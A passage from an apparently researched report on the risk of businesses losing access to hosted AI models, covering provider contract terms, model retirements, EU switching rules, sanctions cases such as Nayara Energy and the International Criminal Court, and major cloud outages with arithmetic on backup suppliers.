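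Smith said that Microsoft never looked at the customer's content and relied on its own business records. He also thanked The Guardian, because its sources had information that Microsoft could not get. Providers that promise not to read their customers' data will often learn of misuse from journalists or their own employees, and then have to decide under public pressure. The cut-off came about seven weeks after the article, so the unit could anticipate it, and The Guardian reported that the unit planned to move the data to Amazon's cloud.

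### What the contracts allow

The standard terms of the two largest providers allow most of these decisions. The table compares Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* with the services agreement that OpenAI published in May 2025. According to ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes to companies' terms, OpenAI revised its agreement in December 2025, so the right-hand column shows its general approach but may not match the current wording.

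| Provider's power | Anthropic | OpenAI (May 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| End the contract without giving a reason | Yes, with 30 days' notice | Not during the agreed term, but it can decline to renew with 30 days' notice |
| End it for a serious breach | Yes, if the customer does not fix the breach within 30 days | Yes, if the customer does not fix the breach within 30 days |
| Stop service because the law requires it | Yes, at once | Yes, without notice where necessary |
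| Suspend service over suspected misuse | Yes, on reasonable belief, with no minimum notice | Yes, after reasonable efforts to notify the customer |
| Most it owes the customer | 12 months of fees, and nothing for a suspension | 12 months of fees, with exceptions such as gross negligence |

Anthropic's right to end a contract for convenience is the broadest of these powers because it requires no fault by the customer. A bank on the standard terms can therefore count on the service for only 30 days at a time. OpenAI's agreement protected customers better, because OpenAI had to wait for the term to end unless the customer broke the rules or became insolvent.

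Suspension is faster than termination and is allowed for a wide range of reasons. Anthropic can suspend a customer if continued service "would result in a material increase in the cost of providing the Services", if one of its own suppliers cuts it off, or if a single user breaks the rules. A bank with thousands of employees could therefore lose the service because of one person. OpenAI's terms were gentler on this last point. The company could ask the customer to suspend the offending person's account and would step in if the customer failed to act.

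A provider can also reduce a customer's service without using any of these clauses. Anthropic offers its service "as available", and its standard terms promise no particular amount of computing capacity. Windsurf complained about lost capacity. If a customer's product needs thousands of answers a minute, lowering its usage limits would do much the same damage as closing its account.

Neither contract would cover the cost of moving to another model. Anthropic's terms exclude lost profits and "costs of procurement of substitute goods or services", the expense a customer would most want to recover after a cut-off. OpenAI's terms excluded indirect losses in general.

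Negotiated contracts differ most from standard ones in how they treat changes of ownership. Cursor's custom agreement with OpenAI allowed OpenAI to cancel within a limited period after a *change of control*, meaning a new owner. OpenAI gave Cursor 76 days' notice, the longest the contract allowed. Anthropic's standard terms have no such clause, and one would add little because 30 days' notice is enough to end any contract. Under those terms, a customer cannot transfer its contract without Anthropic's consent, but Anthropic may transfer the contract if it sells its business. If another company buys the bank's shares, the bank remains the same legal customer and its contract usually continues. If the buyer takes over only the bank's lending business, it would need Anthropic's consent to take the contract too.

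The terms can also change during a contract. Anthropic may update its terms with 30 days' notice, and they incorporate its list of supported countries. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, state that they prevail wherever they conflict with a customer's own agreement. A bank that negotiated a longer notice period would want its lawyers to check that this rule does not override it.

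### How a retirement compares

Hosted models normally become unavailable because the provider retires them, and retirement usually comes with more warning than other cutoffs. Anthropic's published policy has been to give at least 60 days' notice before retiring a public model. OpenAI gave Cursor more than 60 days' notice. Windsurf got less than a week.

How much notice a customer gets depends on how they use the model. At the end of January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o and three other models from ChatGPT on 13 February. Developers kept access to them through the API, according to Windows Report's *OpenAI Cleans Up ChatGPT Lineup, Drops GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 Models*. At the bank, an employee who pasted contract clauses into ChatGPT would have had about two weeks to adjust, while the software that sends contracts through the API would have kept working.

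OpenAI had already tried to retire GPT-4o once, when it launched GPT-5. It brought the model back after users complained that they needed more time to move their work to another one, TechRadar reported. A single company is unlikely to have the same effect as that large consumer backlash.

Resellers set their own dates for ending access to a model. Snowflake, a cloud data company that resells other developers' models, stopped offering Claude Opus 4 and two open-weight OpenAI models on 1 May 2026. Snowflake's *Cortex model deprecations for May 2026* warned that any request naming one of those models would fail after that date. Customers could still get the two open-weight models elsewhere, but they could get Claude Opus 4 only as long as Anthropic kept selling it.

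Even with equal notice, the bank can adapt to a retirement more easily than to a revocation. When a provider retires a model, it normally offers a newer one under the same contract, so the bank mainly has to retest its prompts. After a revocation, the bank may also need a new supplier, which its security and legal teams may have to approve before anyone sends it a loan agreement.

### The gap in Europe's switching rules

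The EU's Data Act protects cloud customers only when they choose to leave a provider. Since September 2025, they have been able to switch with two months' notice, and the old provider must let them move their data and other assets within 30 days. From January 2027, it may not charge them for switching. The Act does not require a provider to keep serving a customer it wants to drop, as The Next Web's *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (2026) points out. European developers who used Cursor were protected only by the notice period in OpenAI's contract with Cursor, which they had never seen.

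It is also unclear whether the rules cover model APIs, since no court or regulator has decided the question. The rules apply to "data processing services", which the act defines in terms of on-demand access to a shared and scalable pool of computing resources. A model API arguably fits, since customers share the provider's machines and use as much as they need. The argument against is that customers don't control the machines and are buying answers from one particular model.

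A ruling in customers' favour would let the bank take its prompts, its logs and any examples it had uploaded to adapt the model. The provider would still own the weights, so although leaving would be cheaper, the bank would have nothing that could do the same work elsewhere.

Competition law can sometimes force a dominant company to supply a customer. A complaint usually takes years, though, and the customer would have to show that the provider is dominant, which is difficult while three strong providers compete for the same business.

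### Models that customers never get

A provider can also keep a customer's existing models running but refuse to sell it the next one. OpenAI withheld Astra from Cursor until the December agreement. Similarly, Windsurf users could reach Claude Sonnet 4 only with their own API keys until July 2025. This puts the customer at a disadvantage to competitors that can offer the better model, and the disadvantage grows with each new release.

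Providers sometimes withhold a model from all customers. Reuters reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October 2026, because the model fell short of the company's standards in tests of whether it behaved as intended. A later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, went on sale in November.

Future delays could be much longer. On 24 November Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their strongest internal models can be safely released, and that staff are debating whether to keep future frontier models internal. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company may slow down or hold back.

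The bank's loan reviews would continue, as they did during the staged release of GPT-5.6. Companies whose software competes with the labs' products face a greater risk. A lab could use its internal model to improve its own products while its competitors had only an older model, and they would fall behind without receiving any notice.

### Which customers should worry

Businesses that compete with a provider or resell its models face a real risk of being cut off. Windsurf and Cursor sold access to models inside products that competed with the providers' own coding tools, and each lost or nearly lost a supplier within weeks of news about a new owner. Anthropic's terms allow it to suspend customers who use its service to build "a competing product or service". As providers add products of their own, more customers will fit that description.

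Companies with majority Chinese ownership face an even clearer risk, because Anthropic's rules exclude them. Military, intelligence and police customers also risk losing access, because a provider may decide that their work breaches its terms after employees or journalists object to it.

There is much less evidence of providers cutting off ordinary firms. None of the five cases involved a bank, retailer or manufacturer using a model for routine work, and providers have an obvious reason to keep such customers, who pay them and do not compete with them. But the record is biased, because news outlets cover disputes between famous AI companies and are unlikely to report that a small firm lost its account over one employee's misuse, or a mistaken suspicion of it. The contracts permit such suspensions, but it is unclear how often they happen.

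A provider's decision is more likely to affect an ordinary firm through its software vendor than directly. The engineers who used Windsurf and Cursor worked for many kinds of businesses, most of which had no dispute with Anthropic or OpenAI. The Menlo survey found that companies buy most of their AI tools ready-made, so a firm may depend on contracts between its vendors and their model providers. It has no right to see those contracts, and the provider sends any notice to the vendor. Windsurf told its customers about the loss of Claude after it had begun to remove the models.

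## What sanctions have done to cloud and software customers

Sanctions are government orders that forbid dealings with particular people, companies or countries. Suppliers cut off cloud and software customers because of sanctions before anyone depended on frontier models. Those cases can help planners work out who might lose access to a model, how quickly, for how long, and how they could regain it.

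| Customer | Government measure | How fast access ended | How long the loss lasted | What brought access back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner, 2025 | EU sanctions on the company | 3 to 9 days | 3 to 9 days | Microsoft gave way just before a court hearing |
| Karim Khan, prosecutor at the International Criminal Court, 2025 | US sanctions on him by name | Within about three months | No reported return | Nothing, and he changed provider |
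| Adobe's users in Venezuela, 2019 | US order against the Venezuelan government | Planned for 12 weeks after the order | It never took effect | A US licence |
| GitHub's users in Iran, 2019 | Long-standing US sanctions on the country | No notice | About 17 months | A US licence |
| Business software customers in Russia, from 2022 | Western sanctions, in stages | Weeks to two years | Years | Very little, so customers found substitutes |

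### Nayara's lost week

Nayara runs a refinery at Vadinar, in western India, with about 8% of the country's refining capacity. The Russian oil company Rosneft owns 49.13% of it. On 18 July 2025 the EU included Nayara in new sanctions against Russia, and Microsoft then suspended Nayara's email and Teams chat. Employees lost access to official email and company data, so Nayara turned to Rediff, an Indian internet company, to keep them in touch, according to Hydrocarbon Processing's *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy*.

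Reports disagree about when the suspension began. Rediff's *Microsoft Restores Services To Nayara* (2025), a news agency story, puts it on Monday 28 July. Informist's *Nayara Energy withdraws plea in HC after Microsoft restores critical svcs* (2025), written on 30 July, puts it in the previous week, between 21 and 27 July. Informist is very probably right, because the Delhi High Court issued notice to Microsoft on 28 July, and Nayara's lawyers needed time before that to draft and file a petition. The agency may have confused the suspension with Nayara's public statement, which came out on 28 July. Microsoft restored everything at 10am on Wednesday 30 July, shortly before the hearing.

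Nayara withdrew its petition against Microsoft once it had its email back, according to Thyagarajan's *Nayara Energy withdraws plea against Microsoft after services restored*. The judge allowed Nayara to return if the problem recurred but never decided whether Microsoft had been entitled to suspend the service, so the next customer in this position has no ruling to rely on. Nayara nevertheless announced that the court had decided in its favour, and WorldECR's *Indian court rules for sanctioned refiner in Microsoft services dispute* (2025) repeated the claim in its headline.

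WorldECR notes that neither US nor Indian law required the suspension. The EU's sanctions stayed in force after 30 July, when Microsoft said it was still discussing "service continuity" with the EU. If Microsoft could serve Nayara under the sanctions on 30 July, it could probably have done so the week before. EU officials may have reassured Microsoft privately during that week, but neither side has said so.

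Losing email was a small part of the damage to Nayara. Its refinery cut output because storage was running out and shipowners wanted to end their contracts, and Microsoft could fix neither problem. Nayara had told the court that its staff lacked the data they needed for daily work, but two days later it told the public that there had been "no disruption to business continuity".

### The International Criminal Court

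In February 2025 President Trump sanctioned Karim Khan, then chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, after the court had issued arrest warrants for Israel's prime minister and former defence minister. In May the Associated Press reported that Khan had lost access to his Microsoft email account and moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service.

Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, replied that the company's actions had not amounted to a "cessation of services" to the court. This is consistent with AP's report, because a provider can close one person's account and keep serving the institution. According to heise online's *Microsoft denies mail blockade at the International Criminal Court*, a spokesperson said Microsoft had been in contact with the court throughout the process that led to Khan's exclusion. Techzine reported that Microsoft would not explain what it meant by "disconnection".

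One of Microsoft's leading spokespeople later testified to British MPs that the court, "not Microsoft", had turned off the account. Microsoft then apologized for an "inaccuracy", according to a summary of The Register's report in Ground News' *Microsoft Throws Spox Under the Bus in ICC Email Flap*. It asked the Business and Trade Committee to correct the record but still maintains that the court made the decisions about user access, according to Briefly's *Microsoft asks UK Parliament to correct US sanction evidence*. Who closed the account remains unclear.

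Heise online reported that by June 2025 Microsoft's lawyers had concluded that the company only provides a technical platform and that customers decide which employees may use it. This would protect an institution with a few sanctioned employees, though its own administrators might then have to decide whether to lock out a colleague. Microsoft also promised European governments a contract clause that keeps open the option of going to court if another government orders it to suspend their cloud services. The clause does not guarantee uninterrupted service during the case.

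The United States later sanctioned more of the court's judges and prosecutors. One judge, Kimberly Prost, told a Dutch newspaper that all her American services, including her credit cards, stopped without warning, according to Dagblad010's *VS leggen nieuwe sancties op aan de 'schurkachtig' ICC* (2026). Benjamin Thorne, a legal scholar who studies the court's use of technology, told Justice Info for *How sanctions can weaponize US tech against the ICC* that the prosecutor's office slowed down in the first months but investigations continued.

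On 31 October 2025 the International Criminal Court confirmed that it would replace Microsoft Office with openDesk, an open-source package from a company owned by the German government. By September 2026 it had stopped using Microsoft's software, according to Nieuws.nl's *ICC bereidt zich voor op meer sancties VS, gestopt met Microsoft* (2026), citing the Financial Times. The court had also paid staff months in advance and made emergency arrangements for banking and health insurance.

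Moving the International Criminal Court's evidence is harder than replacing its word processors. In 2022 the court signed a five-year, $2.5 million contract with Relativity, a Chicago company whose cloud software stores evidence and helps staff search it. The prosecutor's office also keeps evidence in eVault, a service from a Boston company. In September 2026 the court decided to drop every system from companies under US jurisdiction, according to CNews' *Больше никакой Америки. Международный уголовный суд полностью отказывается от ИТ-сервисов из США* (2026). The work was therefore still unfinished more than a year after prosecutor Karim Khan lost his email.

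On 9 October 2026 the United States sanctioned the International Criminal Court itself. The first reports, including Quell's *‘Piece by piece’: Trump administration vows to dismantle International Criminal Court* (2026), described the sanctions as cutting the court off from American technology companies. But the Treasury issued four licences the same day, including one that exempted information technology services, according to Xinhua's *U.S. sanctions International Criminal Court* (2026). That licence has no end date and lets American companies keep supplying and maintaining the court's business software, according to Sputnik's *媒体：国际刑事法院尽管遭受制裁仍能继续与美国IT公司合作* (2026). Sputnik is Russian state media, but it was relaying a Dutch newspaper's report, and its account is consistent with Xinhua's.

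The general licence for keeping the court running lasts only 180 days, until early April 2027. After that, the Dutch bank ABN Amro could face heavy US penalties if it keeps handling the court's money, according to *ABN Amro caught in crossfire amid ICC sanctions* (Gore-Langton, 2026). The court spent a year preparing to lose its software, but its most urgent problem may now be banking. It is still working, though EenVandaag's *Internationaal Strafhof staat onder zware Amerikaanse druk, maar zet door* (2026) reported on 28 November, two days before the planned start of the trial of the former Philippine president Rodrigo Duterte, that the sanctions were hurting it financially and digitally.

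### When a whole country loses a service

In August 2019 President Trump froze the Venezuelan government's assets in the United States and barred Americans from dealing with it. Although the order did not target ordinary Venezuelans, Adobe, which sells Photoshop by subscription, announced in October that it would deactivate every account in the country by the 28th. It first refused refunds, then agreed to them. On the day of the deadline, it said the US government had given it a licence to continue.

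In July 2019, GitHub, a Microsoft-owned service where programmers store and share code, restricted paid accounts and private projects for users in Iran, Syria and Crimea without warning. Public projects stayed open to everyone. GitHub's chief executive, Nat Friedman, said that, as the company understood the law, it could not give advance notice. GitHub obtained a US licence for Iran in January 2021 and restored full service there.

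Russia lost Western business software more gradually. Microsoft, Oracle and SAP stopped new sales in March 2022, weeks after the invasion of Ukraine, but programs already installed kept running. In December 2023, the EU banned supplying Russian companies with business-management and industrial-design software. Microsoft then told corporate customers that they would lose cloud products in March 2024. A Russian company with software on its own servers therefore had much longer to adapt than one that rented the same functions over the internet.

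Russian users kept running old copies without support, used pirated ones, and bought domestic products. The domestic products worked best for accounting and payroll, because the Russian company 1C already dominated that market and had built its software around Russian tax rules. They worked much less well for industrial design and large databases, where companies had years of work stored in Western formats. In March 2022 President Putin ordered state bodies to stop using foreign software in critical infrastructure by January 2025. Many operators missed that date, and officials gave them more time. After almost three years, the most specialized software had still not been replaced.

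### Why providers cut too broadly

Adobe's plan and Microsoft's suspension of Nayara were both over-compliance, since they went further than the law required. The reason is mostly arithmetic. Suppose a provider earns profit $R$ from a customer, faces a penalty $F$ if serving that customer turns out to be illegal, and puts the probability of that at $p$. Checking the customer's status costs $c$. Keeping the customer pays only if

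$$R > pF + c$$

Companies that violate the ICC sanctions risk a criminal fine of $1 million. A customer who brings in $50,000 in profit stops being worth serving once the provider thinks there is a 5% chance that doing so breaks the law, even if checking costs nothing. An hour of a lawyer's time costs more than Adobe earns from a Venezuelan designer who pays a few hundred dollars a year. Providers therefore drop thousands of small customers without reviewing them individually.

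The penalties also include up to 20 years in prison, which a company cannot take on for an employee. The rules are vague. Zoé Paris, who works for a coalition of groups that support the ICC, told Justice Info that her colleagues ask themselves daily what "material support" and "providing services" mean.

Crude methods of identifying customers make errors in applying sanctions worse. In December 2018 Slack, a workplace chat service, closed the accounts of people who lived outside Iran but had once connected from there, and later apologized. Anthropic had a similar problem in June 2026, when it could not separate foreign users from Americans.

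Companies outside the United States over-comply too. They can be liable for "causing" an American company to break the rules, and the US can sanction them for supporting a sanctioned person, according to Baker McKenzie's *OFAC publishes regulations to implement the executive order imposing sanctions*. ProcoliX, a Dutch provider of cloud services and secure email, gave up its contracts with the ICC in September 2026, according to CNews' *Америка бьет по Европе* (2026). The United States sanctioned the court as an institution only the following month. Investico's *Organisaties die opkomen voor mensenrechten stoppen met leveren bewijsmateriaal* found that at least 20 human rights groups have also stopped or sharply reduced their work with the court because of the sanctions.

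The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), which administers US sanctions, often licenses companies to wind down their dealings with sanctioned parties. OFAC's *General License No. 10* (2025) allowed 30 days for dealings with those it had blocked on 4 September 2025. Such a grace period does not fix the problem, because the licence permits a provider to continue service but does not require it to, and a nervous provider can stop on the first day.

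Governments can try to limit the effect of foreign sanctions. Dutch ministers have been talking to the ICC's suppliers to prevent over-compliance, and the EU could invoke its *blocking statute*, a law that bars European companies from obeying certain foreign sanctions. The Dutch foreign minister calls that the "nuclear option". ABN Amro would then have to choose between breaking European law and risking American penalties.

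### Control of the hub

In a 2019 article, the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman called governments' use of this kind of dependence *weaponized interdependence*. Global networks tend to run through a few hubs, because everyone gains from connecting where everyone else already is. A government with legal power over a hub can cut opponents off from the network, which Farrell and Newman call the *chokepoint effect*, and watch what passes through it, which they call the *panopticon effect*. One of their examples is SWIFT, the Belgian cooperative that carries payment messages between banks. SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks in 2012 under EU sanctions, and US investigators have used its records to trace terrorists' money.

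Woodward and Rogoyski argue that frontier AI fits the theory, with a few products and the clouds that serve them as the hub. The panopticon effect may also apply, since every contract a bank sends to a hosted model passes through the provider's machines.

In Nayara's case, the customer was Indian, the provider American and the sanctions European. A global provider has staff, customers and assets in many places, so several governments can put pressure on it. The bank from the earlier examples could protect itself from a US export order by buying from a European model provider, but ProcoliX's decision suggests this would protect it less well from US sanctions.

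Satellite navigation shows how much governments will pay to avoid such dependence. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000 and afterwards kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Woodward and Rogoyski write that this possibility alone led Europe to build Galileo, China to build BeiDou and Russia to revive GLONASS. Together these systems cost tens of billions of dollars. America's European allies still had GPS, but they wanted a system that did not depend on an American promise, and they also hoped to build up their own space industry. The June 2026 order prompted similar worries, and the French president warned that European governments could not build on models that might be switched off overnight.

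Most new phones read signals from several satellite navigation systems, so ordinary users did not have to choose between them. When Galileo failed for about a week in July 2019, most users noticed nothing because their phones still had GPS. Governments paid for the duplicate system, and users paid only for a slightly better chip. Companies are in a similar position with AI, because others are already paying to train open-weight models. But two models can give different answers to the same question, while a phone gets much the same position from either navigation system.

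### How far the record applies to AI models

Most sanctions name their targets. OFAC's *International Criminal Court-related Designations; Venezuela-related Designation* (2026), for example, lists the court's president, Tomoko Akane, with her date and place of birth. The US list has many thousands of names, but the world has hundreds of millions of businesses, so a firm with no sanctioned owners, no sanctioned clients and no offices in a sanctioned country starts from a very low risk. A sanctioned owner or client can raise that risk quickly, as Nayara and ABN Amro found.

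Unlike sanctions, the June 2026 order restricted a product. A customer could not lower its risk by checking its shareholders or dropping a client, and American firms lost the models along with foreign ones. Sanctions are therefore weak evidence of how often such orders will come. They are better evidence of how providers behave once an order arrives, because providers respond to both in much the same way, cutting off access quickly and broadly and restoring it when they feel legally safe.

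Customers in these cases lost service either briefly or for a very long time. Nayara waited nine days at most and users of Fable 5 waited 19, while GitHub's Iranian users waited 17 months and many Russian companies never got their suppliers back. Five cases are too few to prove a pattern, but a plausible reason is that a provider that stopped service out of caution can restore it in a day. If the law forbids the service, customers have to wait for a licence or a political settlement, which they can do little to bring about. The US State Department said that the 180-day licence gives the ICC's member countries time to make progress on American concerns about the court. Three of the court's judges are suing to overturn the sanctions on them, according to MLex's *International Criminal Court sanctioned by US as judges fight blacklisting*.

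Losing access to data was a painful part of the email cases, but it matters less for AI models. Nayara complained that Microsoft was restricting access to Nayara's own data, and Reuters reported that the ICC was backing up evidence in case Microsoft had to stop working with it. A provider usually needs to store very little to run a hosted model. A bank that sends a loan agreement with each request keeps the original, so it would still have every document after a cut-off. It could lose any files, conversation histories and specially adapted models stored on the provider's machines, so it would need its own copies of the files and histories before then. The bank cannot copy out an adapted version of a closed model, so it should keep the examples it used to train it.

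A model is harder to replace than an email service. Khan could write to the same people from a Swiss address the next day, because every email service uses the same standards. The bank could send its loan agreements to another model almost as easily, but a lawyer would have to check whether the new model finds the same clauses.

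## What cloud outages show about backup suppliers

Large cloud outages happen several times a year, so there is much more evidence about how backups behave in outages than in revocations. The companies at fault usually publish detailed accounts. Their accounts of four failures since July 2024 help explain how a customer with two suppliers can lose both, and why a backup can fail when it is needed.

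### Suppliers that share a supplier

On 12 June 2025 requests to Google Cloud began failing worldwide. Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), a software company's notice to its customers, contains Google's full incident report. Google had added a new check on customers' usage limits on 29 May, but the faulty part of the code had never run because no policy had triggered it. On 12 June a policy with blank fields triggered it, and the program running the check crashed. Google copies such policies to every region within seconds, so the program crashed everywhere. Engineers found the cause within 10 minutes and had switched off the faulty code within 40. One of the largest regions still took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes to recover, because the restarting programs overloaded the database they shared.

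Cloudflare, which delivers and protects websites, lost many of its own services for 2 hours and 28 minutes that day because they relied on a storage system hosted partly on another company's cloud (Cloudflare, 2025). The outage affected Workers AI, which runs open-weight models for customers. A bank that reached its main model through Google Cloud and kept a different model on Workers AI as a fallback could have lost both in the same hour, despite having separate contracts. GitLab, where programmers store and build software, had problems for 2 hours and 56 minutes, according to GitLab's *Incident Review* (2025).

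Customers struggle to see such links. ThousandEyes, a network-monitoring company, points out that a supplier's supplier can cause an outage. When Google's cloud failed, Ventrata took an hour to trace its failing checkouts and payments to Google. Google's status page was down, so its first notice also came about an hour late, and some customers' monitoring failed because it ran on Google Cloud. A bank should therefore detect failures and switch to its fallback using software that runs outside the cloud it monitors.

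The AWS failure of October 2025 spread through dependencies inside one company. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) traces it to two programs that update the internet addresses of DynamoDB, a database service. One program was running late and replaced a new list of addresses with an old one. The other then deleted that list because it was out of date. This left the database's address record in AWS's Northern Virginia region empty, so nothing could make a new connection to the database there. Engineers restored the record in under three hours, but the disruption lasted about 14.5 hours because other AWS systems relied on the database. The outage took down the messaging service Signal for hours, according to heise online's *AWS Outage* (2025).

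The outage also affected other regions. For about an hour and a half, customers with data in any region could not use one common type of login to query Redshift, AWS's data-analysis service, because Redshift checked those logins in Northern Virginia.

### Backups that fail on the day

Microsoft's outage of November 2026 was the largest of the year. Microsoft (2026) blamed a hidden defect that froze the servers connecting users to Exchange Online, its email service, when they were under heavy load. The load was high on 12 November because maintenance had taken some servers out of use, traffic from Teams had moved onto the email servers about 15 hours earlier, and it was the middle of the working day in North America. When a server froze, the system sent its traffic to the others, and they froze too, until more than 80% had stopped responding. *Microsoft Explains 'Cascading Failure' That Caused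 Global Outlook Outage* (Spiker, 2026) reported problems in 74 countries and territories within about an hour.

A failover had moved the Teams traffic onto those servers, so one service's backup arrangement helped bring down another. During the outage, Teams, SharePoint and OneDrive could move to a different network path, but Exchange could not. Infoblox's *Anatomy of a Cascading Failure* (2026), which measured the outage from internet traffic, found that email traffic fell by 84% within an hour while traffic to the other services stayed close to normal.

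Fixing the defect did not end the outage. Mail programs and phones kept trying to reconnect, at up to 68% above the normal rate, and the waiting traffic froze each server again as it came back. Microsoft admitted that its automatic recovery tools were not designed for such a broad failure.

AWS ran into a similar problem in 2025. Once the database was back, the system that manages AWS's physical servers had so much overdue work that tasks expired before it could finish them. AWS had no established procedure for this, so its engineers had to work one out during the outage. Later that morning, automatic failover made things worse by removing working equipment from service after health checks wrongly marked it as faulty. Engineers stopped this by turning the failover off.

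AWS's customer-support site switched to another region as planned, but it still locked out legitimate users. One component was returning wrong answers, and AWS had designed the site to bypass that component only when its responses failed. The bank's fallback could have the same weakness. If it takes over only when the main model returns an error message, it won't take over when the model returns an empty list of clauses for a contract that contains six.

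Servers that customers had started before the AWS outage kept running throughout, but attempts to start new ones failed for hours, often with an error about insufficient capacity. A bank that planned to run its own backup model on rented machines, but kept it switched off to save money, could not have started it in that region during those hours.

Backup power can also fail. In October 2026, a cable fault cut the main power to one of Google's three London data-centre zones, and Google also blamed a misconfigured controller, according to *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026). Services had problems for about six hours, affecting customers including HSBC, Lloyds and Revolut.

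### A bad update on the customer's own machines

CrowdStrike sells security software that runs on its customers' computers. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, it sent them a routine update. The update supplied 21 input fields to software built for 20, according to CrowdStrike's *Executive Summary Root Cause Analysis Channel File 291* (2024). The software read past the end of its data and crashed Windows. Microsoft estimated that this affected 8.5 million machines.

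CrowdStrike had a corrected file in place by 05:27 UTC, according to its *Windows crashes related to Falcon Sensor* (2024). That protected computers that came online afterwards, but many that had already crashed could not download it, and staff had to repair them by hand. It took until 29 July for about 99% of the Windows machines to be back online, according to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024). The customers owned these machines and nobody had revoked their access, yet full recovery took far longer than in any of the cloud outages, where the provider's engineers could repair the service for every customer at once.

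This limits what the bank would gain by running a model in-house. The weights change only when the bank replaces them, so no supplier can break them remotely. But the machine that runs them also needs an operating system, drivers and security software, which suppliers keep changing. The bank could install each update on a few machines first, which would have caught the CrowdStrike fault within minutes. This would not catch every fault, because some take much longer to appear. Microsoft's defect had been in use for more than three months before the load was high enough to trigger it.

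### What the outages cost

Howard (2026), in *Insurance Loss Estimates for Microsoft Outage Range From $100M to $700M*, reports three estimates of the insured losses: less than $100 million from the risk-analysis firm CyberCube, $300 million to $500 million from the rating agency Morningstar DBRS, and $700 million from the broker Acrisure. Insured losses leave out much of the harm. The policies usually pay only for losses after the first 8 to 12 hours, and only if the customer bought cover for accidental failures at an outside supplier. CyberCube thought that most customers had lost productivity rather than revenue and had found other ways to communicate.

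Surveys give much larger figures. Haranas cites New Relic's average of $1.85 million an hour for a high-impact outage, and Millward (2026), in *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026 (So Far)*, cites about $900,000 an hour from Splunk. New Relic and Splunk both sell software for finding faults, so they benefit when outages look expensive. At New Relic's rate, 18 hours without service would cost one company $33 million, and the losses of three such companies would reach CyberCube's whole estimate. The bank would do better to calculate how much it would lose if its own workflows stopped for an hour.

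### From percentages to hours

Providers of hosted models, including OpenAI and Anthropic, post uptime on public status pages as a percentage. If a service works for a share $A$ of the year, the hours lost are

$$8{,}760 \times (1 - A)$$

A service with 99.9% uptime is down about 9 hours a year, one with 99.5% about 44, and one with 99% about 88. Microsoft's outage alone limited Exchange Online to about 99.7% uptime for 2026. Haranas's ten largest outages of 2026 also include failures of hosted AI models, with a series of Claude outages in August and an outage of Google's Gemini.

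An availability percentage depends on what counts as downtime. Infoblox saw email traffic collapse for almost 18 hours, while Microsoft's final report put the impact at 23 hours and 50 minutes, according to 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026*. Microsoft also said access was sometimes partial or intermittent. A model that answers nine requests in ten might be listed as available on a status page but be useless for a task that needs forty answers in a row. The bank's own record of failed and slow requests is a better guide to what its reviewers will experience.

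### Whether rival model providers fail together

Rival services can fail together if they share a supplier, as the Google and Cloudflare services did. Haranas reports that Microsoft's outage affected customers including OpenAI and Anthropic, though their models may have stayed available.

They could also fail one after the other, if customers of a failed provider overload the next one. The evidence for this is indirect. It happened between Microsoft's own servers, and Windsurf struggled to replace its lost Claude capacity in 2025. The numbers suggest that the risk is real. If Menlo's 2026 spending shares for Anthropic (55%) and OpenAI (31%) are a fair guide to load, and a quarter of Anthropic's business customers moved to OpenAI during an outage, OpenAI's business traffic would rise by about 44%:

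$$\frac{0.25 \times 0.55}{0.31} \approx 0.44$$

OpenAI also serves hundreds of millions of consumers, so its total load would rise proportionally less, and it could slow their service to make room. It could also limit new business customers before existing ones. Many firms already pay both companies, but an account does not guarantee capacity. A bank that already sends some of its daily work to the second provider will probably have higher usage limits there than one that starts using it in an emergency.

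### Whether several clouds reduce downtime

InfoQ (2025) reported that AWS's analysis of its 2025 failure set off a debate about spreading systems across several regions and leaving the public cloud. The outage gave some support to redundancy, since customers who had paid for live copies of their databases in other regions could keep using those copies, although changes were slow to copy to and from Northern Virginia.

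Critics of using several clouds argue that the extra complexity causes failures of its own. Cloudflare's storage system is a good test of this because it has run with both two providers and one. It originally used two outside providers, according to *Redesigning Workers KV for increased availability and faster performance*, Plushcap's summary of a Cloudflare engineering post. As usage grew, even Cloudflare's skilled engineers found this hard to operate, and the company temporarily relied on one provider. The outage of June 2025 came during that period and lasted two and a half hours because there was no second provider to fall back on.

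Some rough arithmetic can show when a second supplier is worth the trouble. Suppose the bank's main model and its backup each fail for 44 hours a year, independently of each other. Both would be down at once for only about 13 minutes a year. But the backup may share some of the main supplier's failures, the switch to it may not work, and the software that does the switching may break. If $b$ is the share of the main model's downtime that also takes out the backup, $s$ is the chance that the switch fails, and $r$ is the hours a year lost to the switching software, then

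$$\text{hours lost} \approx 44\,\bigl[\,b + (1-b)\,s\,\bigr] + r$$

If a tenth of failures are shared, one in five switches to the backup fails, and the switching software is down for 9 hours a year, the bank would lose about 21 hours a year. That is about half the downtime it would have without a backup, but far more than the 13 minutes expected if the two suppliers failed independently. These inputs are guesses, but the result is fairly robust, since the switching software would have to fail for more than 31 hours a year to cancel the gain. If practice cut failed switches from one in five to one in twenty, the bank would save about 6 more hours a year.

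The calculation counts only whether some model responds, so it would overstate the value of a second supplier if the backup model misses clauses.

### Outages and revocations compared

Outages are frequent and mostly short. In each of the cloud cases, the supplier's engineers worked through the night and restored service within a day or so. Revocations are rare for ordinary firms but usually last longer. The Fable 5 revocation lasted 19 days. Outages come without warning, and revocations may too.

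A rare but long loss of access can add up to more lost time than shorter, more frequent outages. Nineteen days is 456 hours, about 19 times as long as Microsoft's outage. A customer that lost its main model for that long once in twenty years would lose an average of 23 hours a year, about half of what a service with 99.5% availability loses to ordinary faults.

| Defence | In an outage | In a revocation |
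|---|---|---|
| Same model from a second cloud company | Helps if the fault is in the first cloud | Did not help with Fable 5, which every cloud lost |
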